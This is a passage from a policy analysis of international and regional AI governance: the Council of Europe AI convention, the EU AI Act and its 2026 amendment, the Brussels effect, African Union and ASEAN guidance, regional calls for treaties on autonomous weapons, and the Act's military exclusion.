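The five non-members are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey are the only Council of Europe members that have neither signed nor joined through the EU. Georgia has signed both this treaty and the WAICO agreement, which also suggests that governments do not see the two as alternatives.

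The European Parliament consented to the treaty in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026).

At least three of the five ratifications must come from Council of Europe members. The treaty needs three more ratifications, and because the EU is not a member, at least two of them must come from member states. The treaty will enter into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last required ratification. If that ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

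The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified, so the treaty's obligations do not bind it. Ratification looks unlikely under the current administration, which is hostile to international governance of AI. An American government could meet the terms quite easily. It could choose "other appropriate measures" for companies, and Article 33 lets federal countries limit their obligations to fit the division of power between central government and states.

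The EU's voting power under the treaty is also unsettled. It wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If all 21 signatories joined and every other party had one vote, the EU would hold 27 of the 47 votes, a majority. Parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus, so any party could object. If the EU does not get 27 votes, the European Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside it. If they joined, Article 27(2) would apply to Spain directly.

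### Do the exclusions empty the treaty?

When the first countries signed, Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints from commentators that the treaty lacked enforcement mechanisms and created loopholes. The loopholes matter most in combination. For example, a company might sell face recognition software to an intelligence service, the police and a chain of shops in a country that has chosen "other appropriate measures" for private companies. The government can exempt the intelligence service, and the shops may have to follow nothing stronger than a voluntary code, so only the police are clearly subject to all of the treaty's duties.

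The usual justification for these concessions is that they were needed to attract a wide membership. Vladislava Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, gives this some support in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, where she argues that the setting of the negotiations affected how the treaty covers public authorities and private companies. The Council of Europe's explanatory report justifies flexibility in general by the diversity of the parties' legal systems. It mentions the goal of attracting as many states as possible only when discussing the clause for federal countries, but the same goal probably lies behind the private-sector option. The treaty excludes defence for a different reason, since the Council's statute already kept the organisation out of defence matters.

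The critics are right that a party can comply while doing very little about private companies. But "empty" is too strong, because the duties on public authorities and their contractors remain, and governments make many of the decisions that most affect people's rights, such as those on benefits, asylum and policing. People in Council of Europe countries can also take violations of the underlying rights to the European Court of Human Rights, under the older European Convention on Human Rights.

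The results so far make the defence harder to accept. The concessions may have helped win signatures from the United States, Japan and Canada, but no state outside Europe has ratified the treaty. The EU has ratified it, but did not use the private-sector option and already had stricter law. The treaty would have the most effect in countries without comparable AI law, and of these only Bosnia and Herzegovina has ratified it.

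## The EU AI Act as a stricter regional law

The Council of Europe treaty allows its parties to adopt stricter rules, and the EU had done so before it ratified the treaty. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for others and binds many companies outside Europe. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. In July 2026, the EU postponed the most demanding ones by a year or more.

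### Risk levels and general-purpose models

The Act regulates most AI according to its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as collecting images from the internet to build facial recognition databases, or using AI to read the emotions of workers and pupils. The next level, high-risk systems, includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as AI that performs a safety function in a product such as a surgical robot.

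A company that sells a high-risk system must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use, train it on suitable data and keep technical documentation. It must also complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. The easiest way is to follow European technical standards, because the authorities then presume that the system complies.

Some systems are exempt from these duties even though their field is on the high-risk list. For example, a program that only converts CVs to a common format is not high-risk, because it performs a "narrow procedural task". The exemption never covers a program that profiles the applicants. The company decides for itself whether its system is exempt, but if it claims the exemption, it must document its reasons and register the system.

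The third level carries only transparency duties. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. The Act imposes almost no duties for other systems, such as spam filters.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because they have no single use. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale.

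The EU presumes that a model poses such a risk when its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would exceed it. Developers above the threshold can argue that their model doesn't pose such a risk. Unless the Commission agrees, they must test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

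Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for banned practices and 3% for most other breaches.

### Which foreign companies the Act binds

Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, a *provider* must follow the Act if it puts an AI product on the EU market, wherever it is based (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked). A provider is a company that develops an AI product or offers one under its own name. A Californian company that supplies exam-scoring software to a school in Lyon therefore has the same duties as a French competitor, even if the software is free.

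The Act also covers foreign companies that sell nothing in Europe if the output of their system "is used in the Union". Its drafters wanted to stop European companies from avoiding the rules by outsourcing. For example, a Dutch employer might send job applications to a firm in India, whose AI ranks the candidates and returns a shortlist. The Indian firm would have to follow the Act because the employer uses the shortlist in the Netherlands.

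The preamble describes this rule more narrowly, as covering output "intended to be used in the Union". Suppose a consultancy in Chicago ranks candidates for an American client, and the client's Paris office later uses the ranking without telling the consultancy. The consultancy is covered by the wording of the article but not by that of the preamble. Courts use the preamble of an EU law to interpret its articles, but the preamble cannot override them. The EU's Court of Justice does not seem to have ruled on this question yet.

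The rule on output applies to AI systems but not to general-purpose models, so the developer of a model has duties only if it puts the model on the EU market. Before doing so, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, which keeps the model's documentation for ten years. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

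The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, wherever they come from.

### A ceiling for member states

The EU AI Act limits how strict member states' own AI rules can be, because lawmakers wanted to protect the single market. Some member states had begun to explore national rules, and differences between those rules could have divided the market. The Act's preamble therefore rules out national restrictions on AI "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

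There are several exceptions. Article 2(11) lets countries give workers more protection when employers use AI, so Germany could forbid employers from dismissing anyone on an AI system's recommendation. Member states can also be stricter about face recognition and other ways of identifying people at a distance. The Act bans live identification by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, police may use it only if national law allows it.

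National laws with other aims also remain in force if they are not specific to AI. The preamble mentions labour law and the protection of minors as examples. A national ban on advertising gambling to children would still apply to advertisements written by AI. But a government that wanted tougher rules for AI in lending or insurance would generally have to persuade the rest of the EU to amend the Act.

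### The 2026 amendment

The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to give companies more time to comply. The European Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start.

| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
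|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; fines for developers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August | 2 August 2026 |
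| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, lending, education and public benefits | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The standards companies were supposed to follow, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessments were all late, and compliance had therefore become more burdensome than expected. Without the delay, a company would have had to prove that its hiring software was safe before anyone had agreed how to test it. Supporters in Parliament also argued that postponement would prevent legal uncertainty and keep the Act's main provisions intact.

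The amendment also changed some of the Act's content. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. AI in machinery moved to a separate machinery law, which is to include similar requirements by August 2028. With some exceptions, the AI Office became solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose underlying general-purpose model comes from the same company or group. The new ban on sexual images made the Act stricter.

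Critics attacked the delay from opposite sides. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that later deadlines will not fix its design. Standards have to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, and few organisations are qualified to assess a product under several EU laws. She also doubts that anyone except a few leading developers can tell whether a model crosses the 10²⁵ threshold. This objection is weaker because the rule is aimed at those developers. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, also argues that delay is not a solution and that the amendment may have made the rules even more complicated.

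Raposo has a good point about the standards. The Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties once the standards were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. The EU chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. Under the preamble, the Commission is supposed to have the necessary support in place in time, but this doesn't guarantee that it will.

Another criticism is that delaying the high-risk duties could let some systems avoid them permanently. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned before the amendment passed that these could include some of the most sensitive systems. The duties generally apply to systems already on the market when they start only if the design later changes significantly. The European Union confirmed in the amendment that only the date of the first copy matters if the design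 stays the same. For example, a company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 could still be selling new copies in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

The effect of the exemption for older systems depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update software often, and a supplier that replaced the underlying model would probably lose the exemption. But the exemption also gives suppliers a reason not to improve old systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

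For the Spanish welfare agency in the previous section, the Act's detailed requirements will apply from December 2027 if its system is new. If the agency already has the system by then and does not change it significantly, they will apply only in August 2030. Until the requirements apply, Spain may have little room to fill the gap with its own AI law, because the Act already limits national restrictions. The agency must still comply with data protection and discrimination law.

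### The Brussels effect

EU rules sometimes spread to places where they have no legal force. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can export its standards without using international institutions or asking other countries to cooperate. Standards that spread this way could create a global minimum without a treaty.

Bradford set out five conditions for the effect:

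- The market is so large that companies cannot afford to leave it.
- The government has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, for example, while investors can take their money elsewhere.
- Companies find it impractical or expensive to make different versions for different markets. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

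If all five conditions hold, a company has good reason to follow the strictest rules everywhere, because a product that meets them usually meets the looser ones too. Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalls travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation.

The effect is *de facto* when companies change the products they sell outside the EU to follow EU rules, and *de jure* when other governments copy EU law. Either can happen without the other. A company might apply EU rules in Brazil even though Brazilian law does not require it, or Brazil might copy the rules even though companies have not changed their products there.

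To see why the last condition matters, suppose that a company sells hiring software around the world and must meet EU rules in Europe. Applying those rules elsewhere would cost it 3 million euros a year, perhaps because the extra checks delay new features. Maintaining a second, laxer version for other markets would cost 4 million. The company saves 1 million euros a year by selling one version, so customers in Canada get software that meets EU rules. Columbia Business School gives much the same explanation for why multinational companies often extend EU rules to their operations worldwide.

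If the numbers were reversed, so that the second version cost 3 million and applying EU rules elsewhere cost 4 million, the company would split the product, and the EU's rules would have no effect outside Europe. If meeting the rules in Europe cost another 5 million, serving Europe would cost 8 million in total. The company would launch there if it expected to earn 10 million from European customers. If it expected only 7 million, it would stay out, or wait until sales grew or compliance became cheaper.

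AI meets the first four conditions fairly well, although delays in the standards and authorities raise some doubt about the second. Whether it meets the fifth, non-divisibility, depends on the duty. Training a large model is expensive, so few developers would train a separate one for Europe, and a safety test or a policy on copyrighted training data affects the same model wherever people use it. Software features are much easier to separate, because a company can show a notice or switch off emotion recognition only for users in the EU.

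In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively predicted both forms of the effect for parts of the draft Act. They thought a de facto effect was particularly likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. This prediction can't be tested yet because the high-risk duties have not started.

### How companies have responded

The duties for general-purpose models do apply, so they provide better evidence. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

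About two dozen companies were on the code's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

The signatures show that most of the leading Western developers preferred complying to leaving the European market. They are weaker evidence of a Brussels effect. A company that tests a model for the EU has also tested it for users in Canada. But several of these companies had published safety policies before the code existed, so it is hard to tell how much of their testing they would have done without the code.

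Some companies have delayed their European launches. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, months after its release in the United States. Apple and Meta held back AI features from the EU in 2024 and introduced them there in the spring of 2025. Meta also used its licence to bar developers based in the EU from using Llama models that can process images.

These cases show that AI products can be divisible and that companies will delay European releases when the rules are costly or unclear, though the delays can be temporary. They provide little evidence about the AI Act itself, because Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms, and the disputes over Bard and Meta's assistant were mainly about privacy.

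Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur with a tool that adapts lessons to each child. He told the blog that he would not enter the European market because his product would soon be illegal there. The Act allows high-risk educational software that meets its requirements, so "illegal" is too strong unless the tool also did something the Act bans. Still, small companies may stay away because they expect high costs, even if they have misread the law, though one anecdote is not enough to tell how many have done so.

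### How other governments have responded

Few governments have copied the Act so far. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, is among the most similar. It sets special duties for "high-impact" AI and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but its fines are much smaller, at no more than 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars). Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no fines.

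Faveri and colleagues report that Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament was suspended. Colorado passed a broad law that requires companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by AI, but by late 2025 a task force was already working on changes. California passed about 17 narrower laws instead of a general one. The US federal government moved away from the EU's approach in January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety.

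This de jure effect is weaker than that of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which dozens of countries used as a model. The GDPR has had more time to spread, and governments may be waiting to see how the AI Act works. The postponement gives them another reason to wait, since they cannot yet see how the Act's high-risk rules work in practice.

International organisations have also influenced the Act. The EU wanted its definition of an AI system to match their work, and the final wording closely follows the OECD's. This is a small example of the mutual adjustment that polycentric governance requires. It also means that another country can use the same definition without adopting the rest of the Act.

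### Trade law

A stricter region must also keep its rules compatible with its trade agreements. The preamble to the AI Act requires the rules for high-risk systems to be non-discriminatory and in line with the EU's trade commitments.

The most relevant agreement for products is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. It allows governments to pursue legitimate aims such as safety and to choose how much protection they want, but their rules must not treat foreign products worse than domestic ones or restrict trade more than necessary. The agreement covers only goods, such as medical devices that contain AI. An AI model that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, which falls under a separate agreement with looser rules that vary with each country's commitments.

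The AI Act would be fairly easy to defend against a charge that it discriminates against foreign companies, because the same requirements apply to Mistral in Paris and to OpenAI in San Francisco. One exception is that only companies outside the EU must appoint a representative, but the EU could answer that it needs someone within reach of its authorities. A complaint that the rules restrict trade more than necessary might have a better chance, for example if the EU insisted on its own tests when cheaper foreign ones were just as good.

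International standards can make it harder for a region to exceed a global minimum. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments must base their rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aims. Rules that match such a standard are presumed not to create unnecessary obstacles to trade. If the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a test for bias in AI medical devices, EU rules based on that test would become easier to defend, but a stricter European test would become more open to challenge. A global minimum could therefore put some downward pressure on regional rules, even if it was meant only as a floor.

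A government can sometimes keep a rule even after losing a trade case over it. In 1998, the WTO ruled against the EU's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle because the EU had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and the United States imposed tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year until the two sides reached a compromise in 2009. Enforcement is even weaker today because the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can often block the ruling by appealing.

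### American trade pressure

The United States can put pressure on the EU without a WTO ruling. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. The same month, the EU and the United States promised in a joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", although the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. In November the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that the EU could get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium if it changed its digital rules.

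This kind of pressure works by harming people who have nothing to do with the rule it targets. A tariff on steel, for example, gives European steelworkers a reason to oppose a law on AI. The country applying the pressure also avoids the legal question of whether the law restricts trade more than necessary.

Governments can also weaken the Brussels effect by pressuring companies. In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission warned large technology companies that they might break American law if they weakened Americans' privacy or restricted their speech to satisfy foreign rules. He mentioned the EU's law on online platforms, not the AI Act, but a similar warning about AI would affect the company in the hiring software example. If the legal risk in the United States raised the cost of applying EU rules elsewhere from 3 million to 5 million, the company would switch to two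 versions.

There is little evidence that American pressure caused the 2026 amendment. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, after months of tariff threats, but European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral had already called for a two-year pause that July. The late standards were also a problem for everyone. The EU kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, although they fall mostly on American developers. The Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026, and whether it does so will be a better test of how far trade pressure limits the EU.

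## Regional AI policy in Africa, Asia and Latin America

The EU is unusual among regional bodies in having a binding law on AI. The African Union, with 55 member states, and ASEAN, with eleven in Southeast Asia, rely on voluntary guidance. Latin American governments have mostly limited themselves to joint declarations and national bills. But Latin American, Caribbean and West African states do want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Some of the largest military powers do not want such a treaty.

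### The African Union's strategy

The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy is a plan rather than a treaty, so it does not legally bind governments. Its main purpose is economic and social development. Only three of its fifteen areas of action (governance, ethical principles and technical standards) are mainly about rules. Most of the others concern skills, data, research, investment and the use of AI in fields such as farming, health and education.

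Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the strategy into national policy. The African Union offers them training, model laws and help with raising money. It advises them to first apply and amend existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and competition, and then look for gaps, such as the approval of AI for medical use. In *The African Union’s Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori expect data protection laws to play a key role.

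The strategy's strictest proposal is an independent AI Ethics Board. Research groups would apply to it before developing new, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. On paper this goes further than the EU's AI Act, which lets developers train general-purpose models without permission. But the strategy neither obliges anyone to apply nor gives the board power to stop a project. The board would also have no authority outside Africa, where companies train most of the largest models.

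Under its AI strategy, the African Union set aside 2025 and 2026 for national strategies, new institutions and fundraising. A review is due in 2027, and the core projects are to start in 2028. When the African Union adopted the strategy, it counted six members with separate national AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Others have followed, including Kenya in March 2025. The number of national strategies is a fairly weak measure of progress because a government can publish one without passing a law or hiring a regulator.

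### ASEAN's guide

ASEAN (2024) wrote its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* mainly for companies. The guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and advises companies to match human involvement to the level of risk. A company can have a person make every final decision, have a person supervise the system and step in when necessary, or let the system act alone. A hospital that uses AI to help diagnose cancer would probably leave every final decision to a doctor, and an online shop could let its system recommend shoes without supervision.

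The ASEAN guide is voluntary and does not replace any present or future law. It therefore sets no mandatory minimum, but it also does not prevent countries from adopting stricter rules. Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025 without needing ASEAN's permission, whereas Spain would struggle to add its own rules to the EU's.

Fong (2024), in *From Paper to Practice*, describes ASEAN's guide on AI governance and ethics as practical advice for organisations rather than a policy playbook for governments, and warns that the light touch that makes it flexible could also make it ineffective. The US-ASEAN Business Council, in *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, would judge the guide by how closely member states follow it in their national strategies.

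ASEAN has mostly added more guidance since then. It began forming a working group on AI governance in 2024 and published an expanded guide on generative AI in January 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). This guide is also voluntary (Juwita, 2025). It leaves the risks of the most advanced models "for future consideration", whereas the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models are meant to address those risks.

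The original guide is unclear about AI that has both civilian and military uses. It covers "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", which could include dual-use systems or exclude them along with military ones. A company whose drone software can find both diseased crops and soldiers would not know whether the guide applied to it. The ambiguity does little harm while the guide is voluntary, but it would matter if a government copied the wording into law.

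### Why both organisations prefer guidance

Unlike the EU, neither ASEAN nor the African Union can pass laws that apply directly in its member states. ASEAN works by consensus, so a single government can hold up a common rule. The African Union can draft treaties, but they take effect slowly, and a treaty on AI could be out of date by the time it did. The African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection dates from 2014 but entered into force only in 2023, after the fifteenth ratification.

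The members also differ greatly in what they could enforce. The African Union notes large gaps between countries in electricity, broadband, skills and data legislation. In the University of Cambridge report *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) argue that a country without trained staff cannot carry out complex safety checks, whatever the law requires. It therefore makes sense to train staff first.

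Governments may also worry about driving away investors. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, says the emerging economies of Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America rely on foreign investment and technology. It finds that many AI bills in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico appear to lack precision and enforcement mechanisms. In a business bulletin, ASEAN (2024) called its guide "market-driven" and reported that most of its members preferred a voluntary approach.

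Another reason is that many people work outside large companies. Very small businesses employ about 117 million people in ASEAN countries, more than formal enterprises do. A rule written for firms with legal departments would not cover a street trader whose payment app uses AI to decide whether to lend her money. Turobov and colleagues conclude that governments must regulate the tool when there is no employer to regulate. This is a good point, but it is a stronger argument for binding duties on the app's supplier than for voluntary guidance.

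Turobov and colleagues describe capacity-building as a way of enforcing rules, because partners hold one another to account and trained citizens can demand better treatment. Training helps a regulator find out that a lender's software discriminates. But if the lender refuses to change it, the regulator still needs a law that allows it to fine the lender or order the lender to stop.

### What 1,041 policy documents show

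Turobov and colleagues studied 327 documents and press releases, dated 2015 to 2024, from the African Union (99), ASEAN (85), the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC, 72) and the G20 group of major economies (71). An earlier study by their school at Cambridge, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2024), covered 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) combines the two sets for a total of 1,041 documents. It gives the number of bodies as nine but names only these eight.

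The researchers first used a language model to label the 327 documents by theme. They then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand, and mapped which bodies shared themes. A theme counted for a body if it came up at least eight times. Ten themes met this threshold for all four bodies, including education and skills, work, gender equality, climate policy and the digital economy.

Turobov found that the institutions shared priorities, having expected them to split along geopolitical lines. Turobov and colleagues explain this by "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can have the same effect. To reduce bias, for example, APEC favours testing systems under a regulator's supervision, while the African Union wants training data that represents Africans. If both methods make AI fairer, governments can cooperate without adopting identical laws.

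The ten shared priorities are real but rather broad. They include "policy development", "AI strategy and policy" and "transformative AI", which almost any collection of documents about AI policy would contain. The threshold of eight mentions is also low, so work and labour counts as a priority for all four bodies even though it is not among the fifteen most frequent themes for ASEAN or the G20.

Bodies that discuss the same theme may also want opposite things. APEC and the G20 encourage data to flow across borders, while the African Union and ASEAN put more weight on local control. Turobov and colleagues treat these approaches as equivalent too, because each suits the economies that chose it. This stretches the idea of equivalence too far, since a company that wants to move Kenyan patients' records to a foreign server might be free to do so under one approach but not the other.

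Turobov and colleagues also make some guidance sound stronger than it is. They write that ASEAN "mandates" safeguards against bias, but ASEAN's guide only recommends them. Counting themes can hide this difference, because a press release can add as much to the count as a treaty.

A count of documents is good evidence of what officials discuss and how their interests change over time, so it could help the UN Dialogue choose subjects for a global minimum. It cannot show how strict a minimum governments would accept, or whether companies follow existing guidance. To test whether ASEAN's approach protects people as well as the EU's, researchers could follow rejected loan applicants in Jakarta and Lyon and compare how many received an explanation or had a mistake corrected.

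Other research based on policy texts has the same limits. The Asset's *Global cooperation on AI governance under way* describes a comparison that found Spain's thinking on AI had much in common with that of Latin American governments. This suggests that ideas spread between regions, but Spanish companies must follow the EU's AI Act, while Peruvian companies must do so only if they do business in Europe.

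### Regional demands for a weapons treaty

Regional groups have been more demanding about autonomous weapons. Three of them have adopted joint texts that call for a legally binding international agreement.

| Text | Place and date | States | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belén Communiqué | San José, February 2023 | 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean | Urgent negotiation of a treaty with prohibitions and regulations |
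| CARICOM Declaration | Port of Spain, September 2023 | The Caribbean Community | A treaty that bans some autonomous weapons, including those aimed at people, and regulates the rest |
| Freetown Communiqué | Freetown, April 2024 | West African states | Prompt negotiation of a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons |

The Belén Communiqué was the first regional statement on autonomous weapons from outside the UN, according to *Significant act of political leadership as 33 Latin American and Caribbean states* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The states agreed on a goal but not a timetable or a place to negotiate. Article 36, another campaign group, notes in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* that the process also included Caribbean states with no seat in the UN's weapons talks in Geneva.

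The CARICOM declaration is more specific and proposes two bans, which Stop Killer Robots quotes in *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*. One covers unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force "without meaningful human control", and the other weapons designed or used to attack people. Under such a treaty, a navy could probably keep a system that shoots down incoming missiles, subject to rules on its use, but could not buy a drone that hunts for enemy soldiers on its own.

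Caribbean governments are concerned about crime as well as war. Several were dealing with a rise in murders when they adopted the declaration (Richards, 2023, *Caribbean Moving Against “Killer Robots”*). At the time, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador, Ronald Sanders, told police officers, lawyers and diplomats that lethal autonomous weapons were a "clear and present danger" to the region (Sanders, *The Caribbean should ban lethal autonomous weapons*).

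Pacific island states have similar concerns but have not adopted a comparable joint declaration. Stop Killer Robots' August 2026 briefing, *Pacific Island States and the Governance of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes their worries about environmental damage and about repeating the region's history of nuclear testing. They have voted overwhelmingly for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, and some have proposed new international law. In 2023 Palau's vice president warned a conference in Manila about the danger to marine life, on which the country's economy depends (RNZ, 2023).

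ASEAN has been more cautious. In 2025 its foreign ministers expressed concern about the effects of autonomous weapons on regional and international stability, but did not demand a treaty. The Lowy Institute's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI* recommends a narrow, time-limited agreement instead of a ban. The African Union's strategy also mentions autonomous weapons as a risk, but proposes only an expert group to study the effects of AI on peace and security.

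None of these texts is legally binding, so a state that endorsed the Belén Communiqué could still buy an autonomous weapon. A treaty would need support from elsewhere to affect the main military powers. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* lists India, Russia and the United States as the most consistent opponents of a binding agreement.

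Most of these governments give up little by supporting a ban, because their own companies do not make the weapons. Their positions can still be sincere, since small states are more likely to face such weapons than to benefit from them and have good reason to want limits before criminal gangs can afford them.

### Enforcing stricter rules without large AI developers

The African Union and ASEAN are less strict than the EU on civilian AI. The EU also has few large AI developers, so a lack of them does not fully explain the difference. The EU can influence foreign companies mainly because they want to sell to its customers. African and Southeast Asian countries have many customers too, but these customers are spread across dozens of separate legal systems, and most spend less than those in the EU.

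Suppose an AI company earns 1 million dollars a year in each of ten countries, and complying with a strict rule costs 3 million a year. If one country adopts the rule, the company would lose 2 million a year by staying there and would probably leave. If all ten adopt the same rule, the company pays 3 million in total, earns 10 million and stays. But if they adopt ten different rules that each cost 3 million, staying everywhere would cost 30 million, and the company has no reason to remain in any of them.

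Common legal wording is therefore probably the most useful thing a regional body can supply, even one that cannot pass laws. The African Union's model laws could lead to similar national laws if enough members copied them closely. ASEAN's guide is less suited to this because it advises companies and does not offer governments a legal text.

Large countries can enforce some rules against foreign technology companies on their own. Nigeria fined Meta $220 million in 2024, partly over its handling of users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Governments can also regulate the local organisations that use AI. If Ghana required its banks to explain why their software had rejected a loan, foreign suppliers would have to offer those banks software that made such explanations possible. Governments have much less control over how a company trains its model abroad, or whether it tests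 the model for dangerous abilities.

Regions can also make binding rules about weapons without waiting for a global agreement. West African states already have a regional convention on small arms, and Latin America banned nuclear weapons from its territory by treaty in 1967. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bar its members from buying them or allowing them on their soil. It could not stop an outside power from using them in nearby international waters. Members that rely on an outside power for their defence, as Palau relies on the United States, might also find it hard to refuse that power's weapons.

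## Where the EU AI Act stops: military and dual-use systems

The EU's AI Act excludes military AI, while the treaties on autonomous weapons that Latin American and West African states want would cover only military AI. The same software can often help both a soldier and a police officer, so the Act needs a rule for deciding when a system is military. EU lawmakers based that rule on the system's purpose rather than on its design or who uses it.

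### What the exclusion covers

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as companies sell them, or anyone uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted from *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision). The European Union changed other parts of Article 2 in 2026 but did not change this exclusion.

"Exclusively" means that a single civilian purpose is enough to bring a system under the Act. A company that sells the same software to an army and a fire brigade must follow the rules for civilian products. Because of the words "in so far", the army's own use of the software remains outside the Act.

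The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so a private contractor that flies surveillance drones for an army is outside the Act, just as the army is. But the exclusion does not cover everything a military body does. If a defence ministry used AI to choose its accountants, it would probably have to follow the Act's rules on hiring, because hiring accountants is unlikely to count as a military purpose.

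*Recital 24* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that move between military and civilian use. A civilian user who takes over a military system, even temporarily, must make sure that it complies with the Act. If an army buys a civilian product, the Act does not apply to the army's use of it, whether or not the army modifies it.

The Act does not define "military". While it was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether the word covered peacekeeping, conflict prevention and other work without lethal force. The EU's founding treaty counts peacekeeping and humanitarian rescue among the tasks of the common defence policy, which suggests that "military" includes them. However, recital 24 gives "humanitarian purposes" as an example of a use the Act covers. An army that used its drones to look for flood victims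 might therefore have to follow the Act.

### Why lawmakers left military AI out

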